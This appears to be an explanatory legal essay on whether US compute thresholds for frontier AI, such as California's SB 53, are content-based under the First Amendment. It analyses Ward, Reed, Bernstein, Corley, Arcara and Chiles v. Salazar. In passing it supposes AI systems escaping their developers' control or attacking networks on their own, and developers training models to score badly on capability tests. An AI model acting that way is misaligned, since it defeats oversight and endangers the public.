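# Compute thresholds for AI, dangerous knowledge, and when a neutral-looking law becomes content-based

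## Compute thresholds and the constitutional question they raise

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies only to AI models trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. American lawmakers have mostly used 10^26. President Biden put that number into an executive order in October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) describes the order as the first live example of such a threshold. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. California then passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains one must publish certain information about it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure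 Law* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

California's rule covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempts those trained with fewer, whether or not they answer questions about chemistry. Yet lawmakers have defended the rule largely by pointing to what people might learn from a model's answers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on the bill, compares a frontier model with a search engine. It says that a search engine might point someone to material on the deadliest pathogens, while a frontier model could pull that material together and guide the person in making a new one.

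The mismatch matters because of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts judge laws that regulate speech because of its content much more strictly than laws that affect speech for other reasons. A rule that counts operations looks content-neutral, but the reasons behind it may make it content-based.

### Counting operations

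A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these steps that a developer uses to train a model. (The American thresholds also count integer operations, which are steps on whole numbers, so the format of the arithmetic makes no difference.)

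A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs through text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the parameters to predict the next token, then adjusts them to make the error smaller. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, engineers usually estimate the total like this:

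training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six adds up the operations in two stages of training. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the model's intermediate results as well as on its parameters.

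Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rule would not cover the model. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. A trillion-parameter model that used a tenth of its parameters at a time could be trained on the same 17 trillion tokens with about 10^25 FLOP.

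FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Pistillo and colleagues liken compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. The California committee's analysis confuses the two when it describes an earlier bill's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need a little over 3,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, which is why developers spread a training run over tens of thousands of chips.

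Experts also disagree about which compute to count. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard, though most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad range of text. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, an early statement of the policy case, would count only that run. Customers often fine-tune a finished model, training it a little further for a special purpose, and Heim thought it impractical to recount each time. California does count a developer's own later fine-tuning. Heim added that precision matters little when each generation of models uses about ten times the compute of the last. That seems right for regulators deciding roughly whom to watch, but precision matters more to a company whose model is at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below a threshold of 10^26.

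### Why lawmakers chose compute

A threshold only identifies certain developers, and the rest of the law sets out what they must do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier bill, sorts thresholds into four groups. They can be based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model (which includes compute), the model itself (such as its performance on tests of dangerous abilities) or the model's impact (such as its number of users).

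A big practical advantage of compute is that a developer can work out before training starts whether the law will apply, because it knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it plans to use. It can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and it can count users only after release. Some precautions make sense only if the developer knows early, such as Heim's example of cybersecurity during the training run to prevent theft of the model. Outsiders may also be able to check compute. Pistillo and colleagues note that cloud companies already bill by chip-hours, and a regulator could use those records to estimate total operations without learning how the model works.

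Compute also roughly tracks general capability. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as developers add training compute, parameters and data, a pattern described by "scaling laws". Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Because abilities can appear without warning, supporters of thresholds want extra scrutiny for the largest models even before a particular one is shown to be dangerous. When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

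Few of these supporters claim more than a rough fit. The California expert group concluded that compute should not be used alone and may work best as a low-cost first filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats compute as a useful pre-screen that misses capability added when people run a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as an example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong.

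A high threshold also spares universities, start-ups and individual researchers, because compute is expensive. Ten times the compute costs about ten times as much, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million. In its findings, the California Legislature cited "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as a reason. It also reserved the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Business groups objected that small companies can build risky models too, and that the law should be based on the model's risk, not the developer's size.

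Two of these reasons, ease of measurement and concern for small companies, have nothing to do with the content of a model's output. Capability is harder to classify as content-neutral or content-based, because a more capable model is partly one whose output can explain more to the user.

A threshold based on test results, the obvious alternative to compute, would have made the constitutional problem plainer. The California group recommended, as a default, a threshold that matches the law's purpose, which for misuse of dangerous abilities means test results. Such tests are expensive and lack a common standard, and a developer could train a model to score badly on purpose, so lawmakers had good practical grounds for not using them. But a statute covering any model that gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen would also name the subject of the model's output in its text. A compute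 threshold keeps that subject out of the text, so the argument is instead about the law's justification.

### Content-based and content-neutral laws

A content-based law regulates speech because of its topic, idea or message. A content-neutral law may restrict speech, even severely, but for reasons unrelated to these. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* (2023), an opinion article on whether government could cap the size of AI models, gives the example that a city may limit the volume of all amplified music outdoors but not of one genre only.

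The genre rule is content-based on its face, since an official has to listen to what a band is playing to know whether the limit applies. The general volume limit is facially neutral because its text doesn't distinguish between speech based on content. But a facially neutral law still counts as content-based if the government cannot justify it without reference to content, as the Supreme Court explained in Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), drawing on Ward v. Rock Against Racism (1989).

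The test a court applies depends on how it classifies the law. Content-neutral laws that burden speech get intermediate scrutiny. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Most content-based laws get strict scrutiny. Courts presume that these laws are invalid, and the government must prove that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

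The choice of test often decides the case, as the street music example shows. A city can defend a general volume limit by saying that residents need to sleep. That interest is important whatever the band is playing, and the city need not show that it chose the least restrictive rule. If the limit applies only to heavy metal, the city must explain why a loud guitar keeps people awake when an equally loud opera does not, and it can't. A law that fits its purpose this poorly usually fails strict scrutiny, whether it restricts speech that does no harm or leaves out other speech that does the same harm.

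A compute threshold is almost inherently a poor fit for the risks it targets. It covers large models that may be harmless and leaves out small ones, including specialised biology models that Pistillo and colleagues think could pose serious risks. A regulator can accept that mismatch in a first filter, and a court applying intermediate scrutiny might too, but it would count far more heavily against the threshold under strict scrutiny.

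The constitutional question concerns only American governments, state and federal. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". European legislators worried about many of the same dangers, but the First Amendment does not bind them, and European courts do not sort speech laws into these two tiers.

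### The question in three parts

If the rule does not regulate speech at all, neither level of scrutiny applies, and a court would ask only whether the law has a rational basis, a test that governments nearly always pass. The Scientific American article sets out both sides. Supporters of a cap on model size would say that it targets computation and affects expression only incidentally, much as rules for driverless cars govern what software does on the road. Opponents would answer that these models exist largely to produce text, images and music, so limiting computation in practice limits expression. The duty attached to the threshold also matters. A ban on training above 10^26 FLOP would stop a developer from building a model, while SB 53 makes developers publish information, which raises a separate concern about compelled speech that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges.

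Whether a compute threshold's justification is content-based depends largely on how the feared harm would come about. Instructions for making a pathogen are harmful only once someone understands them, so the harm is communicative, meaning that it depends on an audience. An AI system that breaks into a power grid on its own or escapes its developer's control needs no audience to do harm. California lawmakers gave both kinds of reasons for the same threshold, along with their wish to spare smaller companies, and a court would have to decide how to treat this mixed justification.

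A court could still uphold a threshold that it found to be content-based. Hardly anyone would deny that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over tailoring. The court would ask whether a count of operations identifies the dangerous models closely enough, and whether a narrower rule would be sufficient. The outcome would also depend on what the law requires of the developers it covers. A duty to send the state a short report is easier to defend than a requirement to get a licence before training a model.

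## Junger, Corley and Chiles: does a limit on training regulate speech at all?

At Reed's second step, a court considers whether a facially neutral law is content-based because of its justification. That step applies only if the law burdens speech. A speed limit slows a newspaper's delivery vans, but no court would ask why the city chose it before letting the police enforce it against them. If a compute threshold is like a speed limit, California lawmakers' worries about what people might learn from a model are constitutionally irrelevant.

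A developer who challenges a threshold therefore has to point to some speech that it burdens. That speech could be the training software that engineers write, their choice of text for the model to learn from, the weights (trained parameters) that the training produces, or the answers that the finished model produces for people to read. The closest appeals court rulings concern software and date from around 2000.

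### Source code as speech

In the 1990s the State Department classed encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper, a computer program and a set of instructions in English. The department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. It later dropped its claim over the paper, and the Commerce Department took over the licensing. But putting the program on the internet still counted as an export under the rules, since foreigners could read it there.

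Bernstein won by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). His program was in source code, the form in which programmers write and read software. A computer has to translate source code into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before running it. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only the code's ability to control a computer. The majority rejected this argument because computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and the same reasoning would then give officials power over what people say aloud. It held the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline for decisions, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

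The majority did not decide whether the rules were content-based, but it remarked that if the government was trying to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as opposed to encryption products, it was striking at the heart of the First Amendment. Judge Nelson dissented. He thought source code was more like conduct, because nearly everyone who obtains an encryption program wants to use it to encrypt something, not to read it. The circuit's judges then voted to rehear the case, and the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (September 1999) withdrew the opinion. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

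Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute over encryption programs he wanted to post on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form. A trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that the code's function overshadowed anything it expressed. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The appeals judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, although the code's function affects how far the government may regulate it. Because the government had just changed the export rules, the judges sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the rules were valid.

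Both disputes were about publishing code, and a compute threshold leaves developers free to publish. Even under a ban on training above 10^26 operations, a company could print its training software, post it online and teach it to students. It would break the law only by using the software to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Bernstein's and Junger's victories therefore help AI developers less than they first appear to.

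### What people read in code and what computers do with it

In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit had to address the effects of running code. Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could play them. A program called DeCSS broke the encryption, and Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted it on his website. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in such tools. A trial judge ordered the defendants not to post the program or knowingly link to copies of it.

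The appeals judges agreed that code can be speech, in even broader terms than the Sixth Circuit had used. A novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one written in English, however few people could read it. But the judges distinguished code from other instructions. A recipe or a blueprint achieves nothing until a person understands it, decides to follow it and does the work, while code may take effect with a single click.

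The Second Circuit distinguished the information a programmer could get by reading DeCSS from the program's ability to make a computer unlock a film. The Act and the court order applied to DeCSS solely because of that ability, so the judges held that both were content-neutral. They compared these restrictions to a ban on selling skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some keys had slogans on them. They applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the order.

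A language model is much like DeCSS, the skeleton key, when it attacks a hospital's network on its own, but it resembles a recipe when it explains how to grow a pathogen. Corley would help a state that defended its threshold only by pointing to autonomous cyberattacks, but would help much less if the state relied on the danger of biological instructions.

Words are not always speech in the constitutional sense, however. In Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli (2000), the same court had earlier considered Recurrence, a program that generated signals to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers told customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. The court held that the government could make the sellers register as trading advisers, because instructions meant to bypass the user's mind did not serve the purposes of the First Amendment. The judges in Corley stressed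 that this depended on how the sellers had marketed the program, and that its signals might well have been speech to a customer who treated them as advice. Most people use a chatbot's answers as information or advice, so Vartuli probably has limited application to AI, though it is more relevant to models that pass instructions directly to other software.

The court also relied on how directly posting DeCSS could lead to illegal copying. Anyone who received the program could use it at once and send it to others. By contrast, training a model usually leads to harm only if the developer releases the model or loses control of it, and someone then misuses it. A state that wanted to rely on the model's function would have to persuade a court to disregard those steps.

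### Are a model's weights speech?

Lawyers disagree about whether the rulings on code such as DeCSS extend to model weights, which a computer produces by training on trillions of words. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that weights have an even stronger claim to protection than code. He separates algorithms, which are instructions to a computer, from weights, which he regards as data. He accepts that courts will mostly give algorithms intermediate scrutiny, but he argues that weights deserve more because they encode a representation of the training text, which he considers pure speech.

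People also select the text a model is trained on. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social media company's curation of other people's posts as expression, and Paradis thinks the same reasoning covers the curation of training data. He points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, had taken the opposite view a few weeks earlier, when California was considering the bill that Newsom later vetoed. They argue that no human writes weights, because a machine calculates them, and that no human can read them. Leading researchers needed months of work and a lot of computing power just to begin working out what happens inside a medium-sized model. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General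 First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for machines.

Paradis replies that almost all digital speech is unreadable in its raw form. Nobody can read the marks on a CD without a machine, but a law against selling rock music on CDs would plainly regulate speech. The comparison is limited, because a CD always plays the song a musician chose, while the same file of weights can produce a sonnet, a tax calculation or two opposing opinions on the same subject, depending on what the user asks. Paradis admits that weights do not convey a discrete idea as a sentence does, but he says that the law has never required one. He is right, since the Supreme Court has protected music and abstract painting, but unlike weights, those works were made for people to hear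 or see.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, nearly reverse his position. They expect courts to protect algorithms, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss with colleagues, but not weights, which nobody discusses one parameter at a time. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose lift shafts and foundations are functional even though the building as a whole may be expressive. They acknowledge an obvious objection, that a language model's function is to produce expression.

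Mark and Scher also compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. That overstates the ruling in Bernstein, where the judges limited their decision to source code and did not decide about object code. The Second Circuit later found that experienced programmers can and often do read object code, and it saw no reason to deny protection because the language was obscure. Weights are harder to fit into that reasoning because the numbers may contain no message for anyone to read.

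Even if Paradis is right that weights are pure speech, a compute threshold wouldn't necessarily get strict scrutiny. Paradis says that a law regulating the resolution of images or the tone of music would have to survive that test, and that a law on the size of models should too. But music is pure speech, and a city's limit on the volume of all outdoor concerts has to survive only intermediate scrutiny. A limit on the number of operations looks more like a volume limit than a ban on one genre. To get strict scrutiny, a developer would have to show, under Reed's second step, that the reasons for the limit are about content.

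The model's answers are a better starting point for the developer's argument. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) bases part of his argument on the public's right to receive information. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold concludes that readers have a right to information whatever its source. He also cites Smith v. California (1959), in which the Court refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it. Otherwise, booksellers would have stocked fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold thinks that pressure on AI companies restricts readers in the same way.

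Not every judge accepts this. A mother sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with one of its characters. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, saying the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The case later settled. Barthold thinks the ruling was badly wrong, partly because companies make editorial choices about training data and what their models should refuse to do. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect a model's output, but as the speech of the person using it.

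Barthold concedes that a state may regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, and for compute thresholds this concession matters at least as much as his argument. A training run of 10^26 operations takes a lot of electricity, so a state worried about its power grid could presumably limit such runs even on his view. He objects to laws that target speech under another name. To know whether a compute threshold does that, a court would need to know why the state adopted it.

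### Training as conduct

A state will probably argue that training is conduct, because a company runs electricity through chips for several months without communicating anything to anyone. Supporters of a "right to compute" answer that people often compute to express something. The article in *Scientific American* distinguishes the expression in software from the purpose of running it. The artist Refik Anadol, for example, used AI to generate *Unsupervised*, a 24-foot work at New York's Museum of Modern Art, so his computing had an expressive purpose.

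Anadol's case is easy because the computing produced a particular work of art. A frontier developer's training run produces a tool that millions of people may use for art, accounting or fraud. Still, a government that limited the size of printing presses could hardly claim to be regulating only machinery. A cap that prevented a developer from building a language model would similarly limit what the developer could publish and what its users could read.

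Calling training conduct would not settle the matter anyway, because some conduct is expressive. In United States v. O'Brien (1968) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of David O'Brien, who had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. It held that the government may restrict conduct with an expressive element if the law meets four conditions:

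1. The government has the constitutional power to make the law.
2. The law furthers an important or substantial government interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The law restricts expression no more than is essential to further that interest.

The justices refused to strike down the law over Congress's alleged motives, but they did examine the interest the law served. The government wanted people to keep their draft cards so that it could run the draft efficiently. That interest would have been the same if O'Brien had burned his card to keep warm. In Texas v. Johnson (1989), by contrast, the state had prosecuted a man for burning an American flag. It wanted to preserve the flag as a symbol of the nation, and the burning threatened that interest only because of the message it sent. The Court therefore refused to apply O'Brien's lenient test and ruled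 against Texas.

A compute threshold should easily meet the first two conditions if the state can show that the danger is real. Whether it meets the third depends on which danger the state wants to prevent. Stopping a model from escaping its developer's control has nothing to do with suppressing expression, but it is much harder to say that about stopping people from learning how to make a pathogen. The state would therefore face nearly the same question about its reasons under O'Brien as under Reed. In Corley, the Second Circuit observed that the Supreme Court seems to test content neutrality in the same way for speech, for conduct and for activities that combine them.

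The state's more promising argument is that training has no expressive element at all. In Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), officials in New York State tried to close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. New York's highest court applied O'Brien and ruled for the shop. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that no First Amendment scrutiny applied, because the prostitution had no expressive element and the public health law covered any building where it took place. Closing the shop would make it harder to sell books, as would evicting the owner for unpaid rent, but that effect alone did not trigger scrutiny.

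The Ninth Circuit used a similar example in Bernstein. A newspaper that wants to build a printing plant needs a building permit like anyone else, and the judges did not regard ordinary permits as a serious threat of censorship. They treated the export rules differently because those rules gave officials regular control over scientific expression. SB 53 is closer to the building permit in this respect, since no official decides which models a company may train. A licensing scheme that let officials approve or reject each large model would be closer to the export rules.

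Under Arcara, a law about non-expressive activity still faces scrutiny if expressive conduct prompted the penalty, or if the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. The Court's example of singling out was a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by publications, which it had struck down in 1983. The state exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few of the largest newspapers paid.

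A compute threshold looks much like that tax. Compute is a raw material of AI, and a high threshold exempts all but the largest users. SB 53 also doesn't cover everyone who uses 10^26 operations. It applies only to general-purpose AI models, the best known of which produce text, so a weather service could use that many operations to simulate storms without coming under the law. California could reply that it chose general-purpose models because they can do many different things. A court might accept that explanation, but it would find little guidance in the case law. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that First Amendment scrutiny applied to a burden of this general kind.

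The state's purpose could matter even if training counts as non-expressive. Justice O'Connor agreed with the result in Arcara but added that the case would have been different if the city had used the nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop because of the books it sold.

### Chiles v. Salazar

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder for a state to avoid these questions by its choice of words. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats her clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors, defined to include any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. The law expressly allowed counsellors to support a client's exploration of identity or a gender transition. A counsellor who broke the law could face a fine, probation or the loss of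 her licence.

Chiles challenged Colorado's ban only as it applied to conversation and did not object to its coverage of physical methods such as electric shocks. The lower courts ruled that Colorado was regulating professional treatment and that any effect on speech was incidental, so the law needed only a rational basis.

On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Justice Gorsuch wrote that Colorado could not turn Chiles's speech into conduct by calling it a treatment, because a state could then do the same to teaching or protesting. A court has to ask whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand, even if it regulates conduct in most others. The Court also held that the law discriminated by viewpoint, the most suspect way of regulating content, because it allowed counsellors to express one view about a client's identity but not the opposite view. It sent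 the case back for stricter scrutiny.

Colorado had relied on earlier cases that let states regulate conduct even when this incidentally restricts speech. Gorsuch said those cases cover two situations. A state may restrict speech that is integral to unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. It may also restrict expressive conduct, but "only for reasons unrelated to its content". His example, taken from Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), was an ordinance against outdoor fires, which would not have to pass strict scrutiny when a city enforced it against someone burning a flag.

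A state defending a compute threshold would want to compare it to that ordinance. It helps that the threshold's text mentions operations and not subjects, but the word "only" in the test makes the comparison harder. A city can ban outdoor fires because they spread, without any reason related to flags. California lawmakers did give reasons about what a model might teach people. Read literally, the test would deny the exception to a law with even one such reason behind it. The Supreme Court probably did not mean to go that far. Colorado had written its preferred viewpoint into the statute, so the justices had no occasion to consider a law with neutral text and several different reasons.

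Training also differs greatly from talk therapy, since Chiles only speaks with her clients, while a developer buys chips, uses power and processes text for months before a customer reads a word. The exception for expressive conduct covers only conduct that expresses something, so a state could still rely on Arcara and argue that training does not. After Chiles, however, the state would need to prove this from what developers do and what the law prevents them from doing. The result might differ between developers. A company training a model to predict protein shapes would have a weaker claim than one training a chatbot, and Paradis confines his argument to language models.

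The exception for speech integral to a crime is unlikely to justify a compute threshold. Making a biological weapon is a crime, but a company that trains a general-purpose model is not offering to help anyone make such a weapon, and nearly all of the model's answers will be lawful. The Supreme Court also cited Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), which treated expert advice to terrorist groups as speech even though the government claimed to be regulating conduct.

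Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have upheld Colorado's law because the state was regulating medical care and restricted speech only incidentally. Her approach would help a state that wanted a court to look at a threshold's main object and ignore its effects on expression, but the other eight justices rejected it. Justice Kagan's concurrence, which Justice Sotomayor joined, is more useful to such a state. Kagan wrote that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question, and that the Court has sometimes relaxed its scrutiny when there was no realistic risk that the government was suppressing ideas. A law meant to keep people from getting instructions for a pathogen does not take sides in any debate. A state might therefore argue for a milder test even if its threshold were content-based, though so far only two justices have endorsed Kagan's reasoning in a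 case about professional speech.

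## Ward and Reed: how a neutral-looking law can count as content-based

If a compute threshold does burden speech, a court must then decide whether the threshold is content-based. Its text mentions only a number of operations and a type of model, so a developer arguing that it is content-based would have to challenge the reasons behind it. The test for doing that comes from Ward, a case about loud music.

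### The bandshell in Central Park

The Naumberg Acoustic Bandshell is an open-air stage in New York's Central Park. It faces the Sheep Meadow, which the city set aside for quiet pastimes such as reading, and the apartments of Central Park West lie beyond the meadow. From 1979 to 1986, a group called Rock Against Racism put on a yearly programme of speeches and rock music at the bandshell, using its own sound equipment and technician. Neighbours and park users complained about the noise. In 1984 the group exceeded the city's volume limits despite repeated warnings, and the crowd became abusive when officials cut the power.

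Other performers were too quiet. Some had poor equipment or technicians who did not know the bandshell's acoustics, and crowds that could not hear grew unruly. Some performers also turned up the volume to make up for a poor balance between instruments and voices. The city considered a fixed decibel limit but rejected it because the same level affects listeners differently depending on air temperature, foliage and audience size. In 1986 it instead required everyone to use a sound system the city supplied and a technician it hired.

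Rock Against Racism objected that whoever runs the mixing board controls the mix as well as the volume. It argued that the city was imposing a bureaucrat's idea of good sound on musicians, and so was regulating the content of their music.

In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the group by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy wrote that the "principal inquiry" is whether the government adopted a regulation because it disagreed with a message. He called the government's purpose "the controlling consideration" and wrote that a regulation is content-neutral as long as the government justifies it without reference to the content of the speech.

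The city's main reason was to keep noise out of the Sheep Meadow and nearby homes, which had nothing to do with what was played. Its other reason, sound quality, was harder to classify, since an opinion about good sound can be an opinion about music. Kennedy accepted this reason because the trial judge had found that the technician followed the performers' wishes about the mix and that those who had used the system, for everything from grand opera to reggae, were pleased with it. The city wanted only to ensure that audiences could hear and that performers didn't cover up a bad mix with more volume. Kennedy wrote that trying to impose its own taste would have raised serious First Amendment concerns.

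The Court classified the rule as content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny, without requiring the city to choose the least restrictive method. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that this standard was too lenient. He compared the city's control of the sound equipment to the English government's monopoly on printing presses in the 16th and 17th centuries. He agreed that the rule was indisputably content-neutral, but warned that a complaint about noise can hide a dislike of the music, and quoted the writer Nicolas Slonimsky's remark that new music always sounds loud to old ears.

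Kennedy also wrote that a regulation with neutral purposes remains neutral even if it incidentally affects some speakers or messages but not others. A volume limit, for example, burdens a rock band but not a string quartet. Similarly, a compute threshold does not become content-based just because it covers a few large AI companies and leaves out university laboratories. A developer challenging the threshold would have to show that the state's reasons for it were about content.

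### A volume limit and a FLOP limit

A state defending a compute threshold would want a court to treat it like a volume limit. An auditor can add up chip-hours without reading any of a model's answers, just as an official can read a sound meter without recognising the song. A fixed number also leaves officials less discretion than New York's sound technician had in Ward.

The comparison fails in two ways. First, a volume limit measures the harm itself, or something very close to it. A concert keeps the neighbours awake even if they can't make out the lyrics. New York found decibels an imperfect measure of the nuisance, but they do measure sound. Apart from the electricity it uses, computation itself harms nobody. Lawmakers care about 10^26 operations because of what the resulting model might be able to do, such as explain something dangerous to a person who wants to know it.

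The other difference is that a cap on training compute would change what people could read, as well as how widely it could spread. A band that turns down its amplifiers still plays the same songs. Kennedy relied on this in Ward, noting that the city's rule did not affect the quantity or content of expression beyond the level of amplification. A language model trained with a tenth of the compute, however, will generally know less and make more mistakes. This difference matters much less for SB 53, which does not limit training.

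### Two steps in Reed

The town of Gilbert, Arizona, required a permit for outdoor signs but exempted 23 categories. The rules for an exempt sign depended on what was written on it:

| Type of sign | Maximum size | When it could be up |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | 20 square feet | Any time |
| Political | 32 square feet (16 on residential property) | From 60 days before a primary election to 15 days after the general election |
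| Directions to an event held by a church, charity or similar group | 6 square feet | From 12 hours before the event to 1 hour after |

The Good News Community Church had no building, so it held services in schools and other borrowed places. Each Saturday morning its members put up 15 to 20 signs with the time and place of the Sunday service. The town of Gilbert cited the church twice for breaking its sign rules and confiscated one of the signs. The church and its pastor, Clyde Reed, sued. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the town because Gilbert had not acted out of disagreement with anyone's message.

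All nine justices ruled for the church in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Justice Thomas, writing for six of them, said that a court must first ask whether the law's text draws distinctions based on the message a speaker conveys, a step the Ninth Circuit had skipped. He imagined three signs, one announcing a book club's discussion of John Locke, one urging people to vote for one of Locke's followers, and one expressing a view rooted in Locke's theory of government. Gilbert's code would have treated all three differently, so it was content-based on its face, despite the town's innocent motives.

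Thomas then described a "separate and additional category" of laws that are content-based even though their text is neutral. A law falls into this category if the government cannot justify it "without reference to the content of the regulated speech" or adopted it "because of disagreement with the message" the speech conveys. Thomas took both phrases from Ward. Gilbert's code had already failed at the first step, so he did not need to apply either test, and he wrote little about how a court should apply them.

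He did cite an example, United States v. Eichman (1990), which concerned a flag-burning law that Congress passed after Texas v. Johnson. The law's text contained no explicit limit based on content, but the Court struck it down because the government's asserted interest was related to suppressing expression.

Under Reed, a content-based purpose can make a neutrally worded law content-based, but a good purpose cannot make a law neutral if its text is content-based. Armijo's law review article *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2017) calls purpose a "one-way ratchet" towards strict scrutiny. The Court has departed from this rule for laws on adult cinemas and bookshops, which it has treated as neutral if they target secondary effects such as crime. A state therefore gains little by proving that it had several good reasons for a compute threshold if a developer can show that one of its reasons was both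 content-based and important enough to count.

Thomas's comments on the size of signs give the state some support. He wrote that towns could still regulate many features of a sign that have nothing to do with its message, and he listed size first, ahead of building materials, lighting, moving parts and portability. Justice Alito, in a concurrence that two others joined, also put size first in his list of neutral rules. A compute threshold is roughly a rule about the size of a model, or at least about the effort that went into training it.

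But towns usually limit the size of signs because large ones are ugly, block the view or distract drivers. Suppose a town instead limited all signs to six square feet because the council feared that larger ones would have room for bomb-making instructions. The law's wording would be as neutral as any other size limit, but the council would have adopted it because of what people might read. Lawmakers who support a compute threshold because a larger model could teach someone to make a pathogen are in much the same position.

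Thomas also warned that a law favouring some speakers over others needs strict scrutiny if that favouritism reflects a preference about content. California's wish to spare small companies does not seem to reflect one. The Legislature was concerned about the cost of compliance, and nobody has suggested that it preferred the opinions of small companies' models.

### Fear of a message and disagreement with it

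Worrying about weapons knowledge does not look much like disagreeing with a message. A legislator who fears that a chatbot will explain how to culture a deadly virus is worried because the explanation may be correct. Laboratory instructions also don't express a view that the state wants to keep out of public debate.

The usual argument for compute thresholds doesn't depend on disagreement with what models say, but lawmakers could have other reasons for adopting one. If a state regulated the largest models because it thought they gave left-wing answers, a developer could argue that the state adopted the law because it disagreed with those answers, even if the text mentioned only FLOP.

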